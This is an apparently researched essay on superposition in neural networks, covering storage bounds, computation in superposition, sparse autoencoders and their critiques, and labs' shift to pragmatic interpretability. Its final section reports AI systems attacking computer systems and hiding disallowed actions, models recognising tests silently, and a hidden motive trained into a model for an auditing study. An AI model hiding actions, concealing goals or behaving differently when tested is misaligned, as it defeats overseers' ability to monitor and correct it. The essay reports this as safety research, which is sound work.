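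A rough calculation shows how the required width depends on the number of active features. Suppose k features are active in a layer of width m, and each overlaps by about 1/√m with the direction we want to read. In the worst case, the errors from these overlaps all have the same sign and add up to k/√m, so keeping the total below a fixed tolerance takes a width proportional to k². If the signs are random, most of the errors cancel and the total is about √(k/m), so a width proportional to k is enough.

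In *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026) proved that linear decoders can't do much better than the worst case suggests. For one linear decoder to read every combination of up to k active features to within a fixed error, a layer width of order k² log d is sufficient, and a width of order (k²/log k) log(d/k) is necessary. These bounds hold even if the decoder reads along directions that differ from the features' own. Adding a bias and an activation function to each reading makes little difference.

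More powerful decoders need much less width. Mathematicians working on compressed sensing, the recovery of sparse signals from few measurements, showed in 2006 that a width of order k log(d/k) is enough. Their decoder picks the combination with the smallest total size from all the combinations of features that would produce h, much like the improved decoder for three features in a plane. Doubling the number of active features roughly doubles the width this method needs, but roughly quadruples the width needed by a linear decoder that must handle every combination.

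It is unclear whether language models can exploit this. The search takes many steps, whereas a neuron in the next layer computes one weighted sum and applies one nonlinear function. Vompa cites a proof that transformers can carry out decoding algorithms of this kind, but the proof doesn't show that trained transformers do so.

They may not need to, because a network can afford to fail on combinations that almost never occur. Vompa shows that with random feature directions, a linear decoder reads any one given set of k active features correctly with high probability at a width of order k log d. Without noise, a sufficient width is

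m = (2k/ε²) ln(2d/δ),

where ε is now the largest allowed error in any reading and δ is the probability of exceeding it. For 20 active features out of 100,000, an allowed error of 0.5 and a 1% chance of failure, this comes to about 2,700 dimensions, which is within the range of real language models. The result assumes random directions, though, and training does not choose directions at random.

These theorems are consistent with the linear decoder's poor score in the two-feature example. Shi and colleagues also show that if features are uncorrelated and have equal variance, a linear decoder can account for at most m/d of that variance on average. This limit is one half for two features in one dimension, and less than 1% for 100,000 features in 768 dimensions.

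This is because the theorems measure success differently. A reading of 0.1 for an absent feature counts as correct if the allowed error is 0.5. But a feature that is nearly always absent has very little variance, so frequent small errors like this are enough to make its R² low. A threshold that sets small readings to zero would remove these errors. A linear decoder can therefore be enough to tell which features are on, but accurate recovery by the R² standard still takes a nonlinear step.

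A layer has room for exponentially many features if the number active at once stays the same as we add more. But if each feature is active on a fixed share of inputs, doubling the number of features doubles the number active at once. *Toy Models of Superposition* works out that the number of features can then grow only in proportion to the layer's width, with more features per dimension when features are sparser.

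### Evidence from language models

Superposition is much harder to show in a language model, because nobody has a list of the model's features. Gurnee and colleagues' work on French neurons is among the evidence that models often represent high-level properties linearly. This supports the assumption that features have directions, but it doesn't show whether there are more features than dimensions. Ablating one such neuron in the larger model has a small effect, but this doesn't settle the question either, because a rotated layer would also spread the feature over many neurons.

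The most quantitative evidence comes from scaling laws, which describe how a model's loss falls as the model grows. Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, first studied toy networks in which they could control how many features shared dimensions. When few did, the loss came mainly from features the network had dropped, so how it fell with width depended on how common those features were. When nearly all features shared dimensions, the loss fell roughly as 1/m, where m is the number of dimensions, for a wide range of feature frequencies. This is because, with many more features than dimensions, the limit on overlap puts the average squared overlap at about 1/m, and the squared error from interference is proportional to that average.

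They then examined four families of open models (OPT, GPT-2, Qwen and Pythia) with about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. They treated each token in the vocabulary as a feature whose direction is the row of the output matrix that computes the token's score from the model's final vector. These models have vocabularies of tens of thousands of tokens and at most a few thousand dimensions, so the rows must overlap. Their average squared overlap fell roughly as 1/m. The part of the loss that depends on model size fell as 1/m to the power 0.91 ± 0.04, where the toy model predicts a power of 1. They inferred a power of 0.88 ± 0.06 from published results on Chinchilla, DeepMind's family of models.

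The match is impressive for such a simple theory, but I would not draw strong conclusions from the overlaps themselves, because random directions also have an average squared overlap of 1/m.

The exponents are harder to dismiss, but the larger models were usually deeper as well as wider, so Liu and colleagues have to assume that the loss due to limited depth falls at a similar rate. Tokens are also a special case. They are convenient because the full list is known, but the superposition hypothesis is mainly about features inside the network, such as "this text is French".

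In later work, Guo and colleagues found that the loss in their toy networks falls as 1/m only when the network is wide enough to represent every feature. In narrower networks, the loss depends only weakly on width. We don't know how many features are active at once in a language model, so we can't calculate whether a given model is wide enough. Shi and colleagues propose a more direct test, in which researchers change a model's width or the statistics of its features and check whether interference predicts the change in loss.

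The shapes that features form are weaker evidence. The circle of months in Prieto and colleagues' networks resembles circles found in language models. But they get the same circle when they apply principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which data vary most, directly to the word counts. A circle in a language model may therefore reflect the statistics of the text, whether or not the model has more features than dimensions.

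Superposition might also help explain adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to cause an error. If many features each interfere a little with an important one, an attacker can change all of them slightly and produce a large combined effect. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, the networks' vulnerability to these attacks more than tripled as superposition formed. The researchers hesitated to extend this result to real networks because there are other good explanations of adversarial examples.

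*Toy Models of Superposition* presents superposition as likely in real networks, but treats the geometry as much less certain to carry over. One large difference is that the toy networks only have to reproduce the features they receive, while a language model also has to compute new features from the ones it stores.

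## Can a network compute with features stored this way?

Computation in superposition means computing more functions of the features than there are neurons. If a network only stores features, each feature only has to be read once, and small errors in that reading do no harm because nothing else depends on them. But when a layer computes new features, any errors it doesn't remove pass to the next layer, which adds its own. The results on storage therefore don't show whether networks can compute in superposition, let alone whether trained networks do.

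### Six ANDs from four neurons

The AND of two on-off features is 1 if both are on and 0 otherwise. For example, a model might combine "mentions a capital" with "mentions France" before it answers "Paris". Much of the theory is about how few neurons can compute many such ANDs at once. *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* (Adler and Shavit, 2024) describes a network that sends both inputs of an AND to the same small set of neurons, called an output channel. Channels can overlap, so there can be more channels than neurons.

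A very small version is easy to check by hand. Twelve input features form six ANDs of two inputs each. Four neurons, A to D, form six pairs, and each AND gets one pair as its channel. Each active input adds 1 to both neurons in its AND's channel. Every neuron then subtracts 1 and applies ReLU. To read an AND, we average the outputs of the two neurons in its channel and call it true if the result is above 0.75.

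| Inputs that are on | A, B, C, D | ANDs that read as true | Correct? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both inputs of AB | 1, 1, 0, 0 | AB | Yes |
| One of AB and one of AC | 1, 0, 0, 0 | None | Yes |
| One of AB and one of CD | 0, 0, 0, 0 | None | Yes |
| One each of AB, AC and BC | 1, 1, 1, 0 | AB, AC and BC | No |

All six answers are right when at most two inputs are on. Some channels read 0.5 when they should read 0, but the threshold removes this error. With three inputs on, the network can output true for three ANDs that are false.

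So far the neurons have received exact inputs, but in Adler and Shavit's construction the inputs are in superposition too, so an input that is off can read slightly above zero. Suppose one input of AB and one of AC are on, and every input that is off reads 0.1. Each neuron belongs to three channels and so receives six inputs. Neuron A gets 2.4, B and C get 1.5 each, and D gets 0.6. After the subtraction and ReLU, these become 1.4, 0.5, 0.5 and 0. AB and AC both read 0.95, so the network outputs true for two ANDs that are false. A higher threshold would help if the errors were always 0.1, but they depend on which other features are on, and a true AND may still read only 1.

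Adler and Shavit deal with this by using enough neurons to keep the noise small, and then rounding. For example,

ReLU(2x − ½) − ReLU(2x − 3/2)

is exactly 0 for every x up to ¼ and exactly 1 for every x from ¾ upwards. If all the noise stays within these ranges, none of it reaches the next layer, and one can chain as many layers as one likes. This works because the features are either on or off. A network can't round a feature whose exact strength matters, such as how favourable a review is.

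Adler and Shavit designed these networks by hand, but they report that later work with Dan Alistarh found output channels in small networks trained with ordinary gradient descent.

### The gap between storing and computing

Representing d′ on-off features takes only about log d′ dimensions if the number active at once is fixed. Adler and Shavit proved by counting tasks that computing d′ features can take far more width. Suppose one architecture must be able to perform any task in a family, with only its parameters changing between tasks. Different tasks then need different parameters, so the parameters must contain enough bits to distinguish all the tasks.

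Even putting 1,000 features into a new order takes many bits. There are 1,000! possible orders, so the parameters need at least log₂(1,000!), or about 8,530, bits to specify one. At 8 bits per parameter, that is 1,067 parameters, and a single square matrix with that many entries needs at least 33 neurons.

For the family of all ordered lists of d′ pairwise ANDs, the same reasoning gives a minimum width of order √(d′ log d′). Adler and Shavit's construction needs slightly more, a width of order √d′ log d′. The lower bound assumes a fixed number of layers with square weight matrices and a fixed number of bits per parameter. It holds even if at most two inputs are on at once and the network gets a fixed share of inputs wrong, as long as that share is below one half.

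The bound still allows a layer to compute many more features in superposition than it has neurons. A layer of m neurons can compute at most on the order of m²/log m features this way, or roughly 100,000 for 1,000 neurons if we ignore constants.

The counting argument also applies to whole families of tasks, and a particular task may need far fewer neurons. Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024), in *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, compute every pairwise AND of d features with about d^(2/3) neurons. For 1,000 features, that is 499,500 ANDs from roughly 100 neurons, again ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. The counting argument doesn't limit this result because "all pairs" is a single task. A language model also performs one particular set of computations, but we don't know how regular they are. Arbitrary facts, such as who wrote which book, are probably closer to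 a random list of ANDs than to all possible pairs.

The guarantee for Adler and Shavit's own construction weakens quickly as more features become active. For k active inputs, the required width grows by a factor of order k2ᵏ log d, where d is the number of input features. With 20 active inputs, 2ᵏ alone is over a million, so we can learn little from the construction about a model in which many features are active at once.

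### How errors grow with depth

In *Circuits in Superposition 2*, Linsefors and Bushnaq (2025) examine what happens over many layers when rounding is imperfect. They embed T small circuits, each with c neurons per layer, in one network with m neurons per layer. Tc is larger than m, so the circuits must share neurons.

Interference leaks from active circuits into inactive ones, and in the next layer the inactive circuits' weights carry it back into the active ones. Sparsity protects less here than in storage, because a circuit's weights stay in the network even when the circuit is off. If every neuron passed these errors on, each layer would multiply them by about √(Tc/m). With four times as many circuit neurons (Tc) as network neurons (m), the errors would double at every layer and grow about a thousandfold over ten layers. An earlier version of the framework, by Bushnaq and Mendel, miscalculated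 how errors spread.

Linsefors and Bushnaq avoid this growth by assuming that inactive circuits tolerate small errors, so that their neurons stay at zero when their inputs change a little. A neuron that serves only inactive circuits then blocks the error, and only neurons that also serve an active circuit let it through. If at most k circuits are active, the number that fit is about

m²/(k²c²),

leaving out constants and logarithmic factors. Without sharing, 3,000 neurons have room for 1,000 circuits of 3 neurons each. With sharing, the formula allows about 40,000 circuits if 5 are active at once, but only about 1,100 if 30 are, so sharing then gains almost nothing. These limits keep errors small on every input. If only the average error matters, about 33,000 circuits still fit with 30 active.

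The construction has no interference errors in its first layer because Linsefors and Bushnaq could place the inputs wherever was convenient. They point out that a trained network can do the same. A toy model with one layer of computation therefore avoids the hardest part of the problem.

### The dispute over compressed computation

The best-known attempt to find computation in superposition in a trained network used such a toy model. In *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, Braun and colleagues (2025) trained a network with 50 neurons to apply ReLU to each of 100 input features. Each feature had a fixed random direction in a 1,000-dimensional residual stream. The trained network did better than an obvious solution, which is to compute 50 of the functions, one per neuron, and ignore the rest. It therefore seemed to compute more functions than it had neurons. Braun and colleagues called this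 compressed computation. They doubted that it was quite the same as computation in superposition, because they suspected that the network's solution depended too little on sparse inputs.

*Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition* (Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues, 2026) traced the improvement to an unintended mixing matrix added to the answers the network has to learn. The matrix comes from interference between the 100 random directions, which are not exactly perpendicular. The network can lower its loss by fitting part of this matrix, without computing any additional ReLUs.

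The improvement grew with the size of the mixing matrix and vanished when Bhagat and colleagues removed the matrix. The neurons' weights also lay mostly in the space of the matrix's 50 leading directions. A solution derived from the mixing matrix alone gave a similar pattern of losses but did not match the trained network. These results make it very unlikely that the original model computes in superposition.

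*Compressed Computation under L⁴ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition* (2026) accepts that conclusion but trains with the fourth power of each error instead of the square. This could matter because a network that makes an error of 1 on 50 features and none on the other 50 has almost the same total squared error as one that makes an error of 0.7 on all 100 (50 and 49). With fourth powers, the totals are 50 and 24, so ignoring half of the features becomes a bad strategy.

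The paper describes the trained network with three adjustable numbers and a binary code, which is roughly a pattern of zeros and ones that assigns features to neurons. When the researchers substituted their own codes, the loss was only about 1.1 to 1.2 times that of the trained network. This is good evidence that they understood most of what the network had learned, and that training can produce computation in superposition under some conditions. But language models are not trained on the fourth power of their errors, as this network was. This network also has only one hidden layer, so it never has to stop errors from spreading to later computations.

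### Linsefors's argument about MLP neurons

In *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons* (November 2026), Linsefors argues that typical transformers compress features by superposition in the residual stream, but not in their MLP neurons. She limits the claim to well-trained models at or near full capacity, since a model with spare capacity doesn't need to compress its features. She gives four reasons.

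One premise is that superposition everywhere would cause too much interference. Her construction with Bushnaq supports this if many circuits are active at once, because sharing neurons then has little benefit unless the model can tolerate occasional large errors. But the same construction works at every layer if few circuits are active, and Adler and Shavit remove the errors completely when at most two inputs are on. So the strength of this premise depends on how many circuits a language model uses at a time, which we don't know.

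Linsefors also argues that the residual stream needs compression much more. The 307,200 MLP neurons of GPT-2 XL all write to a stream with 1,600 dimensions, or 192 neurons per dimension. Later layers can erase what earlier ones wrote, so the stream needn't hold everything at once, but even one feature per neuron could easily give it more features than dimensions.

According to *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026), when features communicate through too few dimensions, a likely symptom is large weights that appear to connect unrelated features. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, many connections joined features that were never active together across millions of tokens. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that they had no further evidence that superposition caused these connections, and they trained a one-layer transformer to study the problem more closely.

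The MLP blocks may need compression too, even if the stream needs it more. *Compressed Computation* (2025), which trained a toy network to compute pairwise ANDs, draws nearly the opposite conclusion from Adler and Shavit's gap. It predicts that models face strong pressure to fit their computations into as few neurons as possible, because computing takes so much more width than storing. The gap shows that compression is easier in the stream, but a model at full capacity might still benefit from it in the neurons.

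Error correction could reduce that overhead, but Linsefors thinks it is probably not worthwhile. The rounding formula above uses two ReLUs for every value it cleans, and those neurons could have computed something else. Another option is redundancy, which spreads each circuit neuron over several network neurons so that errors average out. In a discussion of hand-coded circuits, *Rotations in Superposition* notes that more redundancy would make some pairs of circuits overlap in more than one neuron, which the error calculations assume never happens.

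However, the total width of the network in Adler and Shavit's construction includes the neurons that remove noise, and it still grows much more slowly than the number of ANDs. Hänni and colleagues also use error-correcting layers to extend their construction to deep networks. With enough very sparse ANDs, superposition therefore saves neurons even after counting those used for correction. These results leave out constant factors, so we can't tell from them whether the same is true in a network of realistic size with many active features.

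Her remaining reason is that VPD, a method from the interpretability company Goodfire that splits a model's weights into components, found fewer active components in the MLP blocks than neurons. A network built like the AND example should yield at least six components from four neurons, so a reliable count below the number of neurons would be strong evidence against computation in superposition. But the count would be too low if VPD missed components or merged several circuits into one. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, found that a neuron adds two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. One would also expect this under superposition, because it works best when features that share neurons rarely occur together.

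## How well can the hidden features be recovered?

To find features stored in superposition, researchers have to estimate their directions from the network's activations or weights. Their main tool has been the sparse autoencoder (SAE), which rewrites each activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

An SAE first passes the activation vector x through an encoder. For each latent i, the encoder has a learned vector uᵢ and a learned number bᵢ, and it computes the latent's activation:

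zᵢ = ReLU(uᵢ · x + bᵢ)

A latent is therefore off unless its weighted sum is positive. The decoder has a direction dᵢ for each latent and rebuilds the vector from the active ones:

x̂ = c + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + …

Here c is a learned constant vector. Suppose an SAE with five latents and c = 0 reads a four-dimensional layer, and one input gives x = (1.3, 2.2, 1.2, 0.9).

| Latent | Weighted sum | Activation | Direction | Contribution to x̂ |
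|---|---|---|---|---|
| France | 2.0 | 2 | (0.6, 0.8, 0, 0) | (1.2, 1.6, 0, 0) |
| Capital city | 1.0 | 1 | (0, 0.6, 0.8, 0) | (0, 0.6, 0.8, 0) |
| Unfinished sentence | 1.0 | 1 | (0, 0, 0.6, 0.8) | (0, 0, 0.6, 0.8) |
| Cooking | −0.4 | 0 | (0.8, 0, 0, 0.6) | none |
| Computer code | −1.3 | 0 | (0, 0.8, −0.6, 0) | none |

The three active latents add up to (1.2, 2.2, 1.4, 0.8), which leaves an error of (0.1, 0, −0.2, 0.1). Researchers add the labels after training the SAE, usually by looking at texts that activate each latent strongly.

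Training adjusts the encoder and decoder to keep the following loss small on average:

‖x − x̂‖² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + …)

Each direction has length 1, and λ sets how strongly the loss penalizes activity. The loss in the example is 0.06 + 4λ. Without the second term, an SAE with eight latents could copy the four coordinates, with one latent for each coordinate's positive values and one for its negative values. The reconstruction would be perfect, but we would learn nothing about the features.

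The penalty makes the SAE underestimate how strongly a feature is active. If only one latent is active and its correct strength is 2, the loss (2 − z)² + λz is lowest at z = 2 − λ/2. Later designs control sparsity differently. A TopK SAE keeps a fixed number of the largest activations and sets the rest to zero, while a JumpReLU SAE learns a threshold for each latent. A gated SAE decides whether a latent is on separately from how strong it is. Shi and colleagues report that gated SAEs often needed about half as many active latents as standard SAEs for the same accuracy, but people who judged the latents without knowing which design produced them found the two about equally interpretable.

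### From a one-layer model to Claude 3 Sonnet

In 2023, Bricken and colleagues trained SAEs whose latents were far easier to explain than neurons, but they studied only a one-layer model, so it was unclear whether the method would work on a model that people actually use. Eight months later, in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's medium-sized commercial model. They trained three SAEs, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents, on the residual stream halfway through the model.

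One latent responded to both mentions and pictures of the Golden Gate Bridge, although the SAE's training data contained only text. Others responded to sarcasm, errors in code or deception. Many responded to the same concept in several languages. Templeton and colleagues warned against inferring too much from the deception latents, because a model can represent lying without lying itself.

On average, fewer than 300 latents were active on a token, and the reconstructions accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the activations. In the largest SAE, about 65% of the latents stayed off across a sample of 10 million tokens, leaving roughly 12 million in use. Templeton and colleagues considered their set of features incomplete and said they had no rigorous way to evaluate whether it captured the model's computations.

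Google DeepMind later released Gemma Scope, a set of more than 400 SAEs for its open Gemma 2 models. Training them took over 20% of the computing power OpenAI used to train GPT-3. According to the release notes, many latents probably overlap, so even 30 million latents would not establish that a model has 30 million features.

Board games allow a stricter test, because researchers know many of the features that a good model of the game should represent. Karvonen and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs and linear probes on their chess transformer. The best SAEs scored 0.85 at reconstructing the board from their latents, against 0.01 for SAEs trained on a transformer with random weights. The SAEs had therefore captured much of what the transformer had learned about chess. The linear probes scored 0.98, but a probe needs labels for the property it is trained to detect.

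### Splitting and absorption

A wider SAE often replaces one latent with several narrower ones. For example, a latent for apostrophes may split into latents for apostrophes in different contexts. The narrower latents may represent finer features that the network uses, but the loss can also reward splitting when there are no finer features to find. Makelov and colleagues (2025) considered data from two round clusters of points in 100 dimensions, which have only two features. A randomly constructed set of 1,000 latents achieved a lower loss than the best set of two latents for every sparsity penalty they tried up to about 7.

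They also found splitting in GPT-2 small. In sentences where the model has to supply the right name, the order of the names, which had only two possible values, was spread over at least ten latents. Most of these were active on small, separate sets of prompts with no obvious meaning in common.

Absorption is harder to notice. Suppose a layer has one feature for "starts with S" and another for the word "short", represented by perpendicular unit vectors w₁ and w₂. The word "sand" gives the activation vector w₁, and "short" gives w₁ + w₂. An SAE with these two directions reconstructs both vectors perfectly. On "short", both latents have activation 1, so the penalty is 2λ.

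If we change the second direction to (w₁ + w₂)/√2 and let the encoder switch the first latent off on "short", the reconstruction is still perfect. The SAE now represents "short" with a single latent at strength √2, so the penalty drops to about 1.41λ. Training therefore favours a "starts with S" latent that fails to respond to "short". Chanin and colleagues (2025) first gave an argument of this kind. The argument doesn't require superposition, because the two feature directions are perpendicular.

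They found a real case in Gemma 2 2B. A latent for words beginning with S agreed well with a probe (an F1 score of 0.81 out of 1) but did not activate on "short", where a latent specific to that word activated instead. Setting the second latent to zero cut the model's score for the correct first letter, relative to the average wrong letter, by more than 6. No other latent changed it by as much as 0.5. Someone who looked only at texts that activate the first latent would not notice that it misses "short", because all of those texts contain words beginning with S.

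Across many SAEs, Chanin and colleagues measured average absorption rates of up to about 35%, with higher rates in wider and sparser SAEs. These figures depend on thresholds they set by hand, and their tests on language models covered only spelling. The Matryoshka SAE reduces absorption by requiring the first few latents to reconstruct the activations by themselves, then a larger group that includes them, and so on. In one comparison, this lowered absorption from 0.49 to 0.05 but also lowered explained variance by two percentage points. However, it works by imposing a hierarchy on the latents that the network may not use.

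An SAE with too few latents merges features that tend to occur together, so making the SAE narrower isn't a solution. We therefore can't determine the right number of latents from the loss alone.

### Would another run find the same latents?

If SAEs discovered the network's own units, two runs that differ only in their random starting weights should find the same units. The evidence is mixed. Leask and colleagues (2025) trained two SAEs with 3,072 latents each and found that 94% of the latents in the first had a close match in the second. However, they counted any cosine similarity of at least 0.7 as a match, which allows the two directions to be up to about 45 degrees apart.

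Gerasimov and colleagues (2026) found that most latents that fail to reappear from run to run respond to rare surface patterns in the text and contribute little to the reconstruction or to the model's predictions. These unstable latents also tended to lie in the same low-dimensional subspaces in each run, which suggests that the SAEs captured the same information but divided it up differently. SAEs may therefore be more reliable for identifying which subspace a model uses than for describing individual unstable latents.

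Changing the width raises a similar problem. Leask and colleagues trained a smaller SAE on the 49,152 directions of an SAE for GPT-2. The smaller SAE explained 55% of the variance in those directions with about four of its latents active at a time. Many latents that look like basic units may therefore be combinations of others. But the sparsity penalty can favor combinations, so we can't tell from this result whether the network uses the combination or its parts as the unit.

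### What the latents leave out

The error in an SAE's reconstruction can greatly worsen the model's predictions. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated that replacing the residual stream at a single layer with the output of one of the best SAEs of the time usually made next-token predictions as poor as those of a model trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the compute. Papers tended to obscure this by reporting losses on a linear scale, on which a rise from 1.5 to 2.0 looks the same as a rise from 4.5 to 5.0, although the first is much worse. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind replied that the conversion to compute is hard to do well, and guessed that SAEs could be useful despite their errors.

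Bigger SAEs help, but perhaps only up to a point. Engels and colleagues fitted a curve to the share of variance left unexplained by SAEs of different widths at one layer of Gemma 2 9B:

0.186 + 2.708 × (number of latents)^(−0.317)

This gives about 31% for 16,000 latents, 22% for a million, and never less than 18.6%, though nobody has tested SAEs wide enough to confirm that floor. The errors are also partly systematic. A linear regression on the original activation could predict part of the error, and wider SAEs did poorly on largely the same passages of text as narrower ones.

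Explained variance is also a poor guide to what matters for the model's behaviour. Braun and colleagues (2024) found an SAE with 593 latents clustered around one high-variance direction. Replacing the model's values along that direction, except at the first token, barely affected the model's output. An SAE trained instead to preserve the model's output and its activations in later layers had two latents in that cluster.

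A component that accounts for little of the variance can also have a large effect on the model's output. Shi and colleagues describe an experiment by Gurnee and colleagues (2026) on vectors that represent concepts inside a language model. They isolated a component that made up 6 to 7% of the variance in these vectors. When they swapped this component for that of another concept, the other concept appeared among the model's top five answers in 59% of trials. Swapping the rest of the vector instead did so in 5%. An SAE that explains 65% of the variance could therefore have captured most of what the model uses at that layer, or little of it.

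### Random directions that score well

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov et al., 2026) reports perhaps the most damaging result. Korznikov and colleagues trained SAEs on real language models while restricting how much part of each SAE could learn. In some SAEs, they froze either the decoder's directions or the encoder's weights at their random starting values. In others, they let the decoder's directions move but kept each one's cosine similarity to its starting direction at 0.8 or higher.

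These restricted SAEs scored almost as well as ordinary, fully trained ones on several common tests. In one test, a language model tries to predict when a latent is active from a written description of it. The restricted SAEs scored 0.87 and the ordinary ones 0.90. In a test of detecting a concept from a single latent, the restricted SAEs scored 0.69 and the ordinary ones 0.72. In a test of editing one fact about something without changing others, the restricted SAEs scored 0.73 and the ordinary ones 0.72. The directions of ordinary SAEs also stayed close to their random starting values during the first tenth of training, and reconstruction had mostly stopped improving by the end of that period.

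An SAE can still learn a lot under these restrictions. Even with a frozen decoder, training can adjust the encoder to make each latent respond selectively. The limit of 0.8 also lets a direction move considerably toward a feature. In a space with thousands of dimensions, a random direction r is nearly perpendicular to any particular feature direction w, but the direction 0.8r + 0.6w satisfies the limit and has a cosine similarity of about 0.6 with the feature. The result shows that high scores on these tests are weak evidence for the directions an SAE has learned, though not that the directions are useless.

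Some tests do distinguish restricted SAEs from fully trained ones. When researchers used five latents instead of one to detect a concept, the restricted SAEs scored 3 to 8% lower. Makelov and colleagues found that SAEs with frozen decoders were markedly worse at controlling how GPT-2 small chooses between names. The editing test was informative at only one of the three layers that Korznikov and colleagues examined, because at the other two every SAE scored near 0.5.

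The benchmarks also have problems. Chanin (2026) tested several of them on artificial data with known features. The tests included a perfect SAE, which had 4,096 of the true directions and the exact strength of each on every input. One standard benchmark score ranked it below 11 of 35 SAEs trained on the data.

Good reconstruction doesn't prove that an SAE has found the network's features, because very different sets of directions can reconstruct the same activations. In the absorption example, both SAEs had zero reconstruction error, and the wrong one had the lower sparsity penalty. Zhou and Klindt (2026) prove in *Complete or Sparse* that sparse methods can recover the true features if few are active at once and the network compresses them in a way that keeps all such combinations distinct. But we can't check these conditions in a language model without already knowing its features.

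### Transcoders and parameter decomposition

Even perfect SAEs wouldn't explain how a network turns one set of features into the next. If we train one SAE before an MLP block and another after it, the connection between a latent in the first and a latent in the second runs through all the block's neurons, and its strength changes with the input. A transcoder avoids this problem. It is built like an SAE, but it is trained to predict the block's output from the block's input.

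Suppose a transcoder latent has activation z and writes along a direction d, and a latent in a later transcoder reads the residual stream with the weights u. The first latent then directly adds

z × (d · u)

to the weighted sum of the second. If z is 2 and d · u is 0.5, it adds 1. Only z depends on the input, so researchers can calculate d · u once from the weights and apply it to every prompt. The formula treats attention patterns as fixed, however, and says something about the model only if the transcoders imitate its MLP blocks well.

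It is unclear whether transcoders predict an MLP layer's output better than SAEs reconstruct activations. Dunefsky and colleagues (2024) found that transcoders matched or beat SAEs in GPT-2 small and two Pythia models, but the Gemma Scope team found them worse at all six layers it tested in Gemma 2 2B. Both teams mention that uneven tuning could affect such comparisons. Transcoders that write to several layers seem to leave out less. In an 18-layer model, they raised the weighted share of input-to-output paths that avoid error terms from 37% to 61%.

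Parameter decomposition splits the weights instead of the activations. Any weight matrix is a sum of matrices that each read from one direction and write to another. The goal is to find a sum in which only a few of these components matter on any given input. Goodfire's VPD tests this by letting an adversary choose which supposedly unimportant components to remove. If removing some combination changes the output, training penalises the decomposition. Linsefors cites VPD in her argument against superposition in MLP neurons.

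VPD split about 28 million weights of a small language model into 38,912 components, most of which went unused. Between about 6,500 and 7,000 components were in use even when the number available varied from half to four times the original number, whereas the number of transcoder latents in use grew with the number available. VPD's stability is an advantage because splitting is one of the worst problems with SAEs, and it makes the component count better evidence for Linsefors's claim. But a 320-step adversarial search can still find combinations of unimportant components whose removal drastically changes the model's output, so VPD may be missing some of the computation. The model also has only 67 million parameters, and nobody has shown that the method works on a large one.

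### Do SAEs beat simpler methods?

An SAE might be useful even if it doesn't recover the network's exact features, but in *AxBench* (Wu et al., 2025), SAEs were not competitive with simpler methods at detecting a concept in text or at steering a model towards it. One of these methods was to write an instruction in the prompt. Another, called difference in means, takes the average activation on texts with the concept and subtracts the average on texts without it.

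Kantamneni and colleagues (2025) tested classifiers that used SAE latents in conditions that should have favoured them, such as few examples or wrong labels. On average, these classifiers did worse than ordinary logistic regression in every condition. In March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported that linear probes also beat SAE-based ones at detecting harmful intent in users' prompts, especially on kinds of prompts missing from the training data. The team then made SAE research a lower priority.

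Defenders of SAEs replied that critics had been using them badly. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) argued that researchers should choose a latent for steering by its effect on the model's output, not by the texts that activate it. Doing so made SAEs two to three times better at steering and competitive with supervised methods. A later reply to AxBench is titled *Steering LLMs? Actually, Sparse Autoencoders Can Outperform Simple Baselines*.

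Peng and colleagues (2025) accepted that SAEs are a poor way to act on concepts one can already name, but defended them as a way to discover concepts that nobody has thought of. This seems the better defence. The simpler methods in these comparisons start from a named concept, and most need labelled examples of it, so their success is weak evidence about cases where nobody knows what to look for. But this defence gives up much of the original ambition, because a tool can suggest hypotheses without recovering the network's own features.

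### What the laboratories did next

In December 2025 Google DeepMind's team announced a broader change of direction. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, by Smith, Nanda and colleagues, says the team would move from ambitious reverse engineering to problems that matter directly for making advanced AI go well, and measure its progress on concrete tasks with today's models. In his talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda said that one influence on the decision was Anthropic's research on whether Claude 4.5 Sonnet could tell that it was being tested.

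Anthropic's interpretability team made a similar shift more gradually. In June 2026 it was still sharing work on SAEs, including a version that averages over whole turns of a conversation (*Circuits Updates*, 2026). But on 3 December, Lindsey wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) that the team no longer focuses mainly on decomposing models completely into interpretable parts. It now prefers research that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, such as catching misaligned behaviour that a model doesn't mention in its written reasoning.

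Lindsey's reasons have more to do with the models than with the faults of SAEs. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so reading what it does write may reveal less. AI systems have also attacked real computer systems and tried to hide actions they weren't allowed to take, and Anthropic wants to find out why.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., May 2026) introduced one of the newer tools, the natural language autoencoder (NLA). Like an SAE, an NLA compresses an activation vector and reconstructs it, but it uses ordinary text in place of latents. One copy of the language model writes an explanation of the vector, and a second copy tries to reconstruct the vector from that text alone. Reinforcement learning trains both copies to make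 the reconstruction more accurate.

Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a test in which researchers trained a hidden motive into a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku. The motive caused dozens of odd behaviours, such as adding chocolate to every recipe, and an automated investigator had to discover it. Without access to the training data, the investigator succeeded 12 to 15% of the time with NLAs and less than 3% of the time with other interpretability tools, including SAEs. Peng and colleagues recommend SAEs for this kind of open-ended search, so the result counts against their defence, though it comes from one artificial case.

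NLAs also suggested that models often recognise tests without saying so. On 26% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a popular coding benchmark, their explanations indicated that the model thought it was being tested. The same was true in less than 1% of the real conversations Anthropic examined.

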